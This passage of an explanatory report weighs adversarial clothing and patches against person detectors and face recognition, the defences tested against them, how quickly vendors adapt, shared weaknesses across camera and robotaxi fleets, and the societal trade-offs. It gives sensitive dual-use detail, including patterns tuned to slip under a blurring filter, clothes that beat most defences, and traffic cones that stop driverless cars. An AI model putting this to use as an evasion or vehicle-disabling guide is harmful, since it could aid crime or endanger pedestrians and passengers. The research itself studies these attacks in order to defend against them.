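The faint noise was essential. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained with patches alone, the detector had an AP of 35% against patches and less than 2% against two kinds of simulated clothing, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which is no better than an ordinary detector. Adding the noise raised the three scores to 73%, 25% and 20%, and choosing the most sensitive squares raised them to 78%, about 60% and 56%. Doubling the patch's width made the detector weaker against both patches and clothes. The researchers guess that a large patch destroys so much of the person that the model has little left to learn from. For attacks that add noise digitally, Winter and colleagues similarly found that training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims worked better than training on any single attack.

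PBCAT lowered AP by less than one point on ordinary photographs of people. It should not slow the detector down, because it changes only the weights. But it was less reliable on other detector designs. With PBCAT, the transformer-based detector DN-DETR reached 57% against AdvCaT but only 17% against AdvTexture.

A bigger practical problem is that this training needs an already hardened backbone, and the PBCAT team knew of none for current YOLO models. To get around this, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, gave YOLOv8 a different backbone and trained it against faint noise. The resulting detector's AP was only 66% on photographs with no pattern, compared with 96% for a hardened Faster R-CNN. Real cameras often use YOLO, including the Flock camera whose model Swearingen reportedly extracted,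 so the best laboratory results may be hard to reproduce in products.

### Finding and blurring the pattern

Other defences clean up the picture first. They search for areas that look computed, then blur or cover them before running the detector. Zhang, Chang and colleagues search with wavelets, which measure how sharply brightness changes from place to place at several scales. Take a block of four pixels with brightnesses $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One of the finest-scale measurements is

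$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(b + d - a - c)$$

which compares the right-hand column with the left. A plain shirt gives 0, and black and white stripes one pixel wide give 1. The program flags areas where the combined measurements exceed 0.17, with a higher threshold at coarser scales, and blurs them. A pattern looks finer on a distant person than on a close one, so the program repeats this with several settings and merges the boxes that the detector draws.

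An attacker who knows the threshold can print a pattern with less contrast. Stripes with brightnesses of 0.45 and 0.55 differ by only 0.1, so the program doesn't blur them. Patterns of this kind cut an ordinary detector's AP to 59% even with the program in use. However, they barely affected a detector also given adversarial training with faint noise, which kept an AP of 93%. Each defence stops attacks that the other misses, because a pattern strong enough to fool the adversarially trained detector is usually strong enough for the program to find and blur. The best attack the researchers found against the combination still left an AP of 88%.

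The table compares defences on Faster R-CNN. In every case the attacker knew the defence, and the clothes were simulated. The first four rows come from Li, Zhu and colleagues and the last two from Zhang, Chang and colleagues. The two groups' results for the undefended detector were almost identical.

| Defence | AP with no pattern | 2019 patch | AdvTexture clothes | AdvCaT clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
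| None | 96% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches as an extra category (Ad-YOLO) | 90% | 39% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training, faint noise only | 96% | 56% | 31% | 40% |
| PBCAT | 95% | 78% | 60% | 56% |
| Wavelet blurring | 96% | 59% | 16% | 5% |
| Wavelet blurring and adversarial training | 96% | 88% | 70% | 55% |

On one graphics card, the full version of wavelet blurring increased processing time from 22.5 to 57 milliseconds per image, which would cut the frame rate from about 44 frames a second to 18. An older filter called LGS, which smooths areas with sharp changes, made detection worse when the attacker accounted for it. Average precision (AP) against the patch fell to 24%, compared with 37% for a detector with no defence.

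The slowest defence that Zheng and colleagues tested, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a pedestrian to walk out of view. In photographs of real printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. PAD held up well against adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues think this is because its large, complicated model makes attacks hard to compute, but its resistance may only mean that nobody has found the right attack yet.

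### Guarantees, second models and other sensors

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it. ObjectSeeker, for example, covers different parts of the image in turn, so that at least one version should hide the patch and leave enough of the person to detect. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it raised YOLOv3's average precision against a single patch from 32% to 69%, while the best defence without a guarantee reached 87%. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

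In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues attacked ObjectSeeker by filling the whole scene with an adversarial texture. In simulation, the attack reduced the share of people found by a small YOLOv5 detector by 43 percentage points without ObjectSeeker and by 35 points with it. ObjectSeeker's guarantee doesn't cover a pattern that large, so the result doesn't disprove it. A full outfit has the same advantage, because covering all of it in the image would also hide most of the wearer.

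A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If one detector misses a woman in 80% of frames and another misses her in 50%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss her in only 40%. The appendix to *PBCAT* (2025) has some evidence that this works. Patches made for one hardened detector left it with APs of 56% to 78%, and left two other hardened detectors with APs of 60% to 83%. Running two detectors takes roughly twice the computing, and each adds its own false alarms. An attacker can also respond with an ensemble attack, which optimizes a patch against both detectors at once.

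Thermal cameras are a stronger response to ordinary printed clothing, since ink has little effect on the heat a body gives off. Zhu and colleagues adapted to them by making clothing from printed fabric and aluminium film. It still succeeded at least 70% of the time against the eight software defences they tried, including adversarial training and three programs that find patches. Using thermal cameras also means buying a second camera for each site, whereas an attacker needs only the film and some tailoring. Depth sensors measure the distance to each point in a scene, so a flat print should not affect them, but little evidence has been published on how they perform against adversarial clothing.

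Tracking can make up for many missed detections. The detector caught the wearer of Zhou and colleagues' outfit at least once in most clips, and a tracker could use one detection to follow the wearer by position, clothing or gait, though trackers sometimes switch to the wrong person. Someone who expects to be followed can change clothes out of sight, and researchers have also designed patterns that disrupt matching between cameras. There seem to be no good figures for how much gait or clothing recognition helps against someone in an adversarial outfit.

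### One set of clothes against nine defences

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct physical test of these defences. The researchers first tested a patch against FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the detector. At the standard patch size, FNC kept average precision above 53%, while the undefended detector fell to 37%. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and optimised it against FNC, that advantage disappeared. They then tested clothing because it is a practical way to wear a much larger patch.

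The researchers optimised textures on a simulated person and printed four sets of shirts and trousers. One set targeted undefended Faster R-CNN, one targeted an adversarially trained version, one targeted a version protected by FNC, and the fourth was an ensemble attack on all three. Two actors turned in circles 4 m from a camera, and a frame counted as a success if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 sufficiently overlapped the actor. The table gives the share of successful frames for two of the sets.

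| Defence | How it works | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Ensemble clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains against faint noise | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | Filters areas with dense detail | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF | Adds a protective frame to the image | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | Smooths areas with sharp changes | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | Finds and repaints areas with dense detail | 78.91% | 87.50% |
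| APE | Limits strong signals in suspicious areas | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | Finds patches and removes them | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches and removes them | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | Limits strong signals everywhere | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The paper's abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector, which is probably a typo. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 128 frames, and 123 out of 128 is 96.09%.

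The ensemble clothes beat seven defences they were not designed against, which suggests that many defences share a weakness. But three of the nine defences worked fairly well against clothes designed without defences in mind. Adversarial training cut those clothes' success rate from 96% to about 5%. A defender who secretly hardens a detector might therefore stop most existing adversarial clothing until someone finds out and computes a new design.

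The trial was small, with two actors between 178 and 188 cm tall. Neither wore a control garment on camera, although in simulation a random texture had little effect on the undefended detector. The clothes worked best from the front, where they succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence, and less well from the side. At longer distances, success fell against most defences but stayed above 20%.

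The results also predate the strongest defences. Zhang, Chang and colleagues later ran their combined defence on old footage of people in real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes and got an AP of 100% on both. The hardened detector alone scored 99% and 100%. But the clothes' designers had designed the patterns against an undefended detector, so this resembles the 5% result more than the 65% one. Nobody seems to have printed clothes designed to beat PBCAT or the wavelet method and filmed people wearing them. Much of the evidence on both attacks and defences also comes from one group at Tsinghua University, whose members helped create AdvTexture, the thermal clothing and several of these defences. That makes the tests easy to compare, but another laboratory should repeat them.

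#### Why patch defences fail on garments

Most of these defences assume that the pattern is a small object attached to a person. SAC and NAPGuard were trained to recognise patches, and adding either one leaves the detector's scores unchanged for all four sets of clothes, so they probably found nothing to remove. Retraining them on garments would create another problem, because removing a pattern that covers someone from neck to ankle removes most of the person. Harmless prints already cause a similar problem. In simulation, the undefended detector had an AP of 89% with a random texture, but adding SAC cut this to 48%. A defence like that could make a camera miss people in ordinary brightly patterned shirts.

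A garment also gives the attacker far more pixels to adjust. A small patch must outweigh everything else the detector can use, including the legs and the outline of the shoulders, so it usually needs strong contrasts that a filter can find. Clothing covers many of those cues, so each part of the pattern can be less extreme. This may explain why wavelet blurring alone kept AP at 59% against the patch but only 5% against AdvCaT, which uses four camouflage colours.

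### How long adaptation takes

The pandemic produced the best record of vendors responding to a change in what people wear. In July 2020, NIST published tests of 89 face recognition algorithms from before the pandemic, using photographs with digitally drawn masks and unmasked photographs of the same people. The best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of bare faces and about 5% of masked ones, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50% of masked faces. By the end of November, NIST had tested 65 newer algorithms. The best of these failed on about 2.4% of masked faces, and some vendors had cut their errors up to tenfold.

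Adapting facial recognition to face masks took about eight months from the start of the pandemic, though some vendors may have been ready sooner. Conditions were unusually favourable. Every vendor knew about the problem, customers wanted it fixed, and developers could make training pictures by drawing masks on old ones. Vendors face much less pressure to adapt to a pattern that a few hundred people wear.

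Recognition of covered faces has kept improving, but unevenly. The printed snoods that Petrelli and colleagues tested lost much of their effect against newer models within a year, but mainly when the list of candidates was short.

CV Dazzle makeup lost much of its effect as a by-product of general improvements in face detection. The artist Adam Harvey introduced it in 2010 to defeat the Viola–Jones face detector, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in an image. The eyes, for instance, are usually darker than the cheeks below them. Dark paint on a cheek or hair across the bridge of the nose upsets these comparisons. In the following decade, developers replaced such detectors with neural networks that learn from many varied pictures of faces and don't depend on a few fixed comparisons.

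The table lists when each trick appeared and when a newer system first overcame it, at least in part.

| Trick | Appeared | Overcome | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV Dazzle makeup | 2010 | Mid-2010s, no exact date | Neural networks replaced the older detectors |
| Ordinary face masks | Early 2020, in large numbers | By November 2020, in part | Vendors improved their algorithms for masked faces |
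| Fawkes, which alters photographs | July 2020 | March 2021 | A better recognition model, MagFace, came out |
| LowKey, which alters photographs | January 2021 | January 2021 | OpenAI released CLIP, which researchers adapted to faces |
| AdvTexture clothing | 2022 | 2023, shown in later tests | Researchers hardened a detector against faint noise |
| Printed snoods | 2023 trial | January 2024, with a short list | Newer recognition models |

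In at least four of the six cases (CV Dazzle, Fawkes, LowKey and AdvTexture), the trick was beaten by general progress in computer vision, without anyone setting out to beat it. Any improvement in the field could therefore defeat a pattern, even if no operator has heard of it. But the table leans towards failures, because researchers have more reason to report that an old trick has stopped working than that it still works. Attacks can also improve. The hardened detector from 2023 stopped the 2022 AdvTexture clothes, but the ensemble clothes from 2025 beat that detector in 65% of frames.

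All these dates are for laboratory software. Before a street camera improves, someone has to notice the problem, retrain the model and install the new version.

Noticing an attack may be the slowest step in adapting to it. A detector that misses someone leaves no record of the mistake, so an operator learns of it only by checking footage by hand, investigating a crime or reading the news. Publicity can shorten the delay to a day, as when Swearingen presented his patterns at two security conferences. There seem to be no data on how long systems in use have missed people before their operators found out.

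Retraining can be quick. According to *PBCAT*, adversarial training took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for training on faint noise alone. A company with more graphics cards could presumably finish sooner, but it would need to collect examples and check that the new model still works on ordinary people. Nobody has published how long those steps take for a commercial camera.

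Installing the new model could take minutes on a camera that updates over the internet, or years on one whose owner never pays for an upgrade. A police force may also want a fresh accuracy test first. NIST's results show when vendors submitted an algorithm, not when an airport or a police force began to use it. No public dataset seems to track when systems are updated in the field, so any estimate of the total delay is mostly a guess. For a well-publicised pattern and a vendor that updates its cameras remotely, weeks or months seems plausible.

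### Patterns that raise an alarm

A pattern that hides its wearer from a person detector may be easy for another program to find. Zhang, Chang and colleagues found that both patches and AdvTexture had much stronger wavelet measurements than ordinary parts of photographs at nearly every scale. Their program blurs such areas, but an operator could just as easily have it alert a guard. A mismatch between sensors could also trigger an alert, for example when a thermal camera detects a body where the colour camera detects nobody.

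False alarms limit this idea. Suppose 100,000 people cross a square in a day and ten of them wear adversarial clothes. A program that flags 90% of those ten and one in a thousand of the others would raise about 109 alarms, of which nine would be correct. Most of the false alarms would be for people wearing boldly patterned shirts. A guard could look at 109 pictures in a day, but a city with thousands of cameras would need a much more accurate program.

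Attackers can make patterns look more natural, but this makes them less effective. Zheng and colleagues tested the patch-finding program NAPGuard against two kinds of natural-looking patch and three more conspicuous kinds. It improved AP by only 8 and 3 points against the natural-looking patches, compared with 24 to 43 points against the conspicuous ones. But undefended detectors still had an AP of more than 70% against the natural-looking patches, compared with 34% to 44% against the conspicuous ones.

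### Footage that waits for a better model

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, tools people use to alter photographs of themselves before posting them online. A model trained on the altered pictures should fail to recognise the same person in a normal photograph. But nobody can change a picture after a company has copied it, so the alteration has to fool every model the company may ever use. The company can therefore wait for a model that the alteration doesn't fool. It can also run the public tool on other people's photographs and train a model to ignore the changes, which worked in the researchers' tests on pictures of 530 celebrities.

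Live evasion favours the attacker as long as nobody keeps the video, because the operator has to choose a model first and the person in front of the camera can then choose a pattern to beat it. Once a camera has recorded someone in a patterned mask, she can't change the pattern in that recording, just as she can't change a photograph that has already been posted, and the operator can then try other models on it.

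A computed pattern is more vulnerable than an umbrella or a laser to later analysis of the recording, because it leaves most of the face visible and relies on an error that a newer model may not make.

The risk depends on how long operators keep footage. In August 2026 Flock announced that it would cut its standard retention period from a month to a week, according to the civil liberties group ACLU (2026). The company said about 90% of searches already happened within a week. But agencies can choose longer periods, and a new "Evidence Mode" preserves data when a search is tied to a case number. The ACLU warns that, depending on how this mode works, it could preserve data about many people who aren't suspected of anything. The software probably won't improve much in a week, but a case file may keep footage of a disguised person for years.

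A later match can also make future matches easier. Wenger and colleagues note that some operators add pictures to their reference database after identifying the people in them, as US border authorities do with photographs of foreign travellers. If an operator identified someone in a disguise and added the picture, the system would have an example of how that person looks disguised.

### Keeping patterns secret

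noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns secret, according to Fast Company, because defenders cannot train on patterns they have not seen. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered a similar idea for photographs. If a tool used a secret random element for each user, a company might not be able to learn one person's alteration by studying another's. But they knew of no tool that did this successfully, and such a tool would still fail against a company that waited for a better model.

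Wearing a pattern in public also reveals it. Every camera on the route records a copy, and anyone, including a camera maker, can buy a garment. One hoodie shows only one pattern, but a few dozen patterns generated by the same program might have enough in common to train a defense on. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that this could work, since programs trained on many patches usually got better at finding unfamiliar ones, though sometimes only slightly.

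The operator would still have to realise that the detector missed people in the footage. That could take a long time if only a handful of people wear such clothes, and much less if thousands do.

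## Could one pattern blind a whole fleet of identical machines?

A pattern that defeats one camera could plausibly weaken detection on every camera that runs the same model. It probably wouldn't defeat them all on a single walk past them, because each camera sees the wearer from a different angle and distance. Nobody seems to have tested adversarial clothing on a whole fleet. The nearest precedent was in San Francisco in 2023, when protesters used ordinary traffic cones to stop driverless cars from two companies. This seems to have worked on most cars they could reach, but each cone stopped only one car.

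### How alike real fleets are

Flock's network is the best documented. *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it logs passing vehicles in more than 5,000 communities across 49 US states. SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation's Largest Private Surveillance Network*, a blog post that compiles other people's research, puts the number of cameras above 80,000. According to the post's hardware list, the two main number-plate readers, Falcon and Sparrow, have the same processor and Android version and differ mainly in whether they run on solar or wired power.

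The devices also share detection software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59407*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists one version of Flock's DetectionProcessing app as running on plate readers and on Bravo, a box that analyses video from other cameras. Towns probably have little say in what software the devices run, because Flock owns and maintains them, according to Flock Safety (2025). The company can also change the software remotely.

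The rest of the network is more varied. SimeonOnSecurity lists a steerable camera that nobody outside Flock has fully documented, and a software bridge for cameras that customers already own. The network also includes two kinds of police drone, one that Flock designed and an older one built by the Chinese manufacturer DJI. They run different flight software, and little is public about which person detector either uses, if any.

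Outsiders can't tell whether all of Flock's cameras run the same model. An app's version number doesn't reveal which model it loads, and Flock could use different models on different hardware or test a new one in a few towns first. Thresholds and image settings may vary too. Swearingen reportedly obtained the model from one camera. It is a version of YOLOv5, a public design that other vendors can also build on, but it doesn't show what the other 80,000 cameras are running.

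Driverless cars offer clearer evidence that thousands of machines can share the same fault. In June 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several reported incidents of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

### Ten cameras and one pattern

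Suppose a pattern beats model A on 90% of passes and model B on 40%, and a woman wearing it walks past ten cameras. Her chance of never being detected depends on why the pattern sometimes fails. If success depends only on the model, the pattern either beats every A camera or beats none of them, so ten cameras are no harder than one. If each pass is an independent draw, she has to be lucky ten times:

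$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad\qquad 0.9^5 \times 0.4^5 \approx 0.006$$

The first result is for ten A cameras and the second for five of each.

| Cameras on the route | Success depends only on the model | Each pass is an independent draw |
|---|---|---|
| Ten A | 90% | 35% |
| Five A and five B | 36% | 0.6% |
| Ten B | 40% | 0.01% |

With ten A cameras, an average of one detects her under either assumption. But if success depends only on the model, all ten cameras miss her nine times in ten, and all ten detect her the rest of the time. An operator with identical cameras should worry about them all missing her at once, even if their average performance looks fine.

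The 36% figure holds if a pattern's success against one model is independent of its success against the other. If the two models share weaknesses, so that every pattern that beats B also beats A, the figure rises to 40%. A mixed fleet lowers her chances in both cases.

The evidence favours a position between the two columns. An attack's success doesn't depend on the model alone, since printed AdvTexture lost most of its effect between 2 m and 4 m. Lian and colleagues built their benchmark in a simulator partly because researchers can't reproduce the same angles and shadows outdoors, and these will vary far more across ten cameras on ten lampposts.

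The passes aren't independent either, because the woman's build, her rucksack and the weather are the same at every camera. The views are even more alike if the vendor mounts all its cameras at a similar height. Zhou and colleagues' filmed outfit also failed in clusters, working throughout some clips and badly in others.

A rough compromise is to let the conditions vary by day. Suppose the pattern works on 98% of passes on three days out of four, when the light suits it, and on only 66% on the fourth day. The average is still 90%, but the chance of getting past ten A cameras is about 62%, almost all of it from the good days. The woman wouldn't know in advance which kind of day it was.

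The number of times a car passes a camera can affect whether a pattern keeps it hidden. After a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025, police searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras for a grey Nissan. Gioino reports that the car had passed 14 times since the start of the month. If a patterned wrap had a 90% chance of defeating the camera on each pass, independent of the other passes, police would still have had a 77% chance of finding at least one record of the car.

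### Human reviewers and second sensors

A human reviewer can't correct a missed detection that raises no alert. Waymo's cars have a similar limitation because their driving software determines when a situation is unusual enough to request help from staff, according to a document in the Oregon Legislature's records.

Review can also break down across a fleet when many identical machines ask for help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars stopped in the middle of the street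 with their hazard lights flashing.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests that a poor system for ranking and assigning such requests could make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff may have had to free them in the right order. Waymo paused its service and within days announced an update for the whole fleet.

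Nobody attacked the cars that day, but a pattern that lowered many machines' confidence at once might overwhelm their human reviewers in the same way, even if it fooled none of the machines outright. This is speculation, since nobody has published a test of it.

A second sensor helps more directly, because the wearer has to fool both sensors on every pass. Robotaxis carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a flat print should have little effect on either. A second sensor helps less if every machine has the same pair and somebody designs clothes to fool both, as Zhu and colleagues did for colour and thermal cameras.

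The designer also has to decide what the machine should do when its sensors disagree. For a car, the cautious choice is often to stop. That protects the person in front of it, but it also means that anyone who can make the sensors disagree can stop the car.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars, discovered by accident that a traffic cone could disable a driverless car. An activist told Disconnect that members on a group bicycle ride had seen a disabled driverless car with a cone on it. They didn't know whether the cone had stopped the car or somebody had put it there to mark a breakdown, so they tested it with a cone themselves, according to Schneier on Security's *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (2023). They didn't need a copy of the software, and unlike someone in a patterned shirt, they could see within seconds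 whether the method had worked.

In July 2023 the group called for a week of "coning" before a state commission voted on letting Waymo and its rival Cruise expand. A reporter for Mission Local (2023) followed four members one Saturday night and watched them stop one Waymo and two Cruise cars by putting cones on their bonnets. On their best night that week they stopped about ten. They sometimes caught the same Cruise car more than once, recognising it by its name. An NPR report, KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, attributes dozens of such incidents to the group and says the cars stayed put until somebody removed the cone.

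The cones worked repeatedly on cars with different software. But these reports mostly describe successes, and nobody published a count of failed attempts.

The effect on the fleets was small. Waymo had about 100 cars on the streets at any time and Cruise about 300 at night, so ten stopped cars would be roughly 2.5% of the total. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that the pranks had little impact on its fleet, which is consistent with these figures. Activists told Mission Local that company staff could arrive within ten minutes. Every car may have had the same weakness, but stopping them all at once would have taken about 400 cones and enough people to place them.

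It isn't clear why the cones worked. The activists suspected that a cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof. Mission Local wrote that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency. Waymo said the activists misunderstood its cars, and neither company answered NPR's questions about the cause. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who had studied open-source driving software, told NPR that ordinary objects can make such software stop or swerve because its designers make it extremely cautious. Two companies that preferred a stopped car to a collision could easily have ended up with the same weakness.

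#### Did the companies fix it?

Neither company seems to have announced a fix. In autumn 2026, a man in Denver was still using cones to hold Waymos in place while he threw eggs at them, according to Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026). Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police link him to about 30 eggings since September. But he blocks the cars with his own Toyota before putting cones around them, so these incidents don't show whether a cone on the bonnet would still stop a Waymo.

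A complete fix could be dangerous, because road workers rely on cones to keep cars out. Waymo's June recall addressed the opposite mistake, in which cars drove past closures into construction zones. An adversarial shirt, by contrast, exploits an error that serves no purpose, so a vendor can try to train the error away without giving up a safety rule.

#### What the protest cost other people

The group tried to avoid cars with passengers, but dark windows made it hard to see who was inside. On the Saturday Mission Local attended, a woman inside a Waymo swore at the activists as they tried to cone it. Being stuck in a stopped car can be frightening or dangerous. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a later case, unrelated to the cones, in which vandals attacked a Waymo and left its passenger in grave danger.

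The city's transport agency, which had its own objections to the cars, opposed any action that might disable more of them. Police and firefighters had already counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars interfered with rescue work. The protest also failed to stop the expansion, and in August the commission voted 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

#### Stopping the whole service

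Later protests and pranks affected many more cars at once by putting pressure on the company that ran them. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos* that 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street, and the company disabled rides until the next morning. Gazetteer SF reported that robotaxis also withdrew from protest areas in San Francisco after people burned Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

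The cars in a fleet have separate cameras but share one dispatch system and one management, so someone who wants to stop the fleet may do better to target those than to fool thousands of cameras separately. A police force might react differently from a taxi company because it would have more reason to keep its machines at a protest.

### Cameras that record and machines that act

Briefly blinding a camera that records continuously achieves little if someone searches the footage later. Police regularly search Flock's stored video, according to Laperruque (2026) in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow*. Some police forces are testing a newer platform that lets officers mark an area on a map and search it for people by physical description, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P. (2026).

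Flock's plate readers are a partial exception. They save still images when something triggers them, according to Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025). If the software doesn't recognise a vehicle and saves nothing, there may be no picture to search afterwards, so a successful attack on a plate reader has a more lasting effect than one on a video camera. Flock told Gioino that more than half of its new revenue comes from other products, including video and drones, so the exception may matter less in future.

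A machine that acts must decide on the spot. Suppose 1,000 guard robots run model A and are deployed to stop people crossing a bridge. If a crowd wears the pattern and each robot misses any given person 90% of the time, an average of 900 robots fail to react to that person. The crowd doesn't need to fool every robot, and if crossing takes five minutes, an update the next day comes too late to stop them.

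In practice the crowd would have a harder time. The other 100 robots could alert the rest, and an operator who noticed the problem could take manual control or order every robot to stand still and block the way. The crowd would also have to stay invisible in thousands of frames over five minutes, though neighbouring frames are far from independent. No published experiment has tested clothing against a group of robots that share information.

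### When a machine does not see a person

Whether it is safe to be invisible to a machine depends on what the machine does when it sees nobody.

| Job of the person detector | Likely result if it misses the wearer |
|---|---|
| Finding people to follow or stop | The machine leaves the wearer alone |
| Avoiding collisions | The machine may drive or fly into the wearer |
| Holding fire when a bystander is in the way | The machine may shoot with the wearer in its line of fire |

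One model could do all three jobs on the same machine, and the wearer can't choose which of them to disrupt. A pattern that hides a protester from an armed robot's targeting software might also hide them from the software meant to keep the robot from hurting people. If the protester wears the same shirt home, a car's pedestrian detection might miss them as they cross a road.

No one seems to have published a test of adversarial clothing against a production car's pedestrian detection. The closest work tests patches on the kinds of detector that driving researchers use. In a study of autonomous driving, Zhu and colleagues computed a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and measured average precision over many kinds of object, including people.

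| Detector | With a plain grey patch | With the computed patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 59% | 24% |
| Faster R-CNN | 47% | 29% |
| SSD, not used to compute the patch | 57% | 32% |

The computed patch clearly reduced detection more than the grey control did, even on the detector it wasn't made for, but it blinded none of the three. The researchers also printed patches and filmed them in scenes with cars and people. They published those results as pictures, without success rates, so the results don't show how often a car would have missed a pedestrian.

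In their driving simulator, the patch sometimes made the detector report objects that weren't there. That could endanger other people on the road, for example if a car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind can't stop in time. SwRI, an American research institute, has developed patterns that can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it or put it in the wrong place. These patterns don't have to cover the whole object or face the camera directly. The institute warns that somebody could put them beside a road to cause chaos.

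Lidar and radar should protect pedestrians from many such errors, so a robotaxi may be safer than these camera tests suggest. A car that relies mainly on cameras has less backup when the cameras fail. Until somebody tests the clothes on real braking systems, it is safer to assume that a car might not stop for a person wearing them near traffic.

### A check on power and a gap for criminals

One argument for welcoming a shared weakness is that it would keep governments reliant on human police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government that expects many of them to refuse to fire on a crowd may not give the order. Replacing them with machines that simply follow commands would remove that obstacle, unless ordinary people could disable the machines with a cheap shirt.

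Surveillance can be abused in a democracy too. Gioino reports that police in Florida arrested an officer who had searched Flock's data for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times without authorisation. A woman in her position has a strong reason to evade the cameras.

But the camera network that the officer misused also helped police trace the Brown University gunman, and a pattern would work equally well for the gunman. Hostile armies could use one too. RAND argues that the US Defense Department should judge attacks like these by whether an enemy could carry them out in the field and what effect they would have. By that standard, the laboratory success rates are weak evidence of a threat on their own, and an enemy could also use smoke, darkness or ordinary camouflage.

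A weakness that lasts only until the next update probably helps attackers more than protesters. A burglar or a raiding party may need only ten minutes, whereas the protests in Hong Kong lasted for months. A foreign government can also buy one of the machines, take it apart and test patterns in private. Protesters usually can't, so they would be relying on a pattern untested on the real target.

They could keep a pattern secret for an emergency, but then they couldn't test it in public, and a routine update might break it before they needed it. Wearing it in public could also help the operator fix the weakness across the whole fleet. One of Flock's agreements with the Los Angeles police lets the company train its software on anonymised footage, according to an audit that Gioino describes. A pattern worn in Los Angeles could therefore end up in the training data for cameras in other states.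 The police department has since drafted terms that would forbid this.

Operators can reduce the risk by running several different models, though this takes more testing and maintenance. It would also make a patterned hoodie less useful to burglars and dissidents alike. Political limits can be more selective, because a city can forbid some uses of its cameras and keep others. It can also end the contract altogether. Across the United States, 82 Flock contracts ended between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months. Flock says it is still gaining customers about ten times as fast as it loses them.
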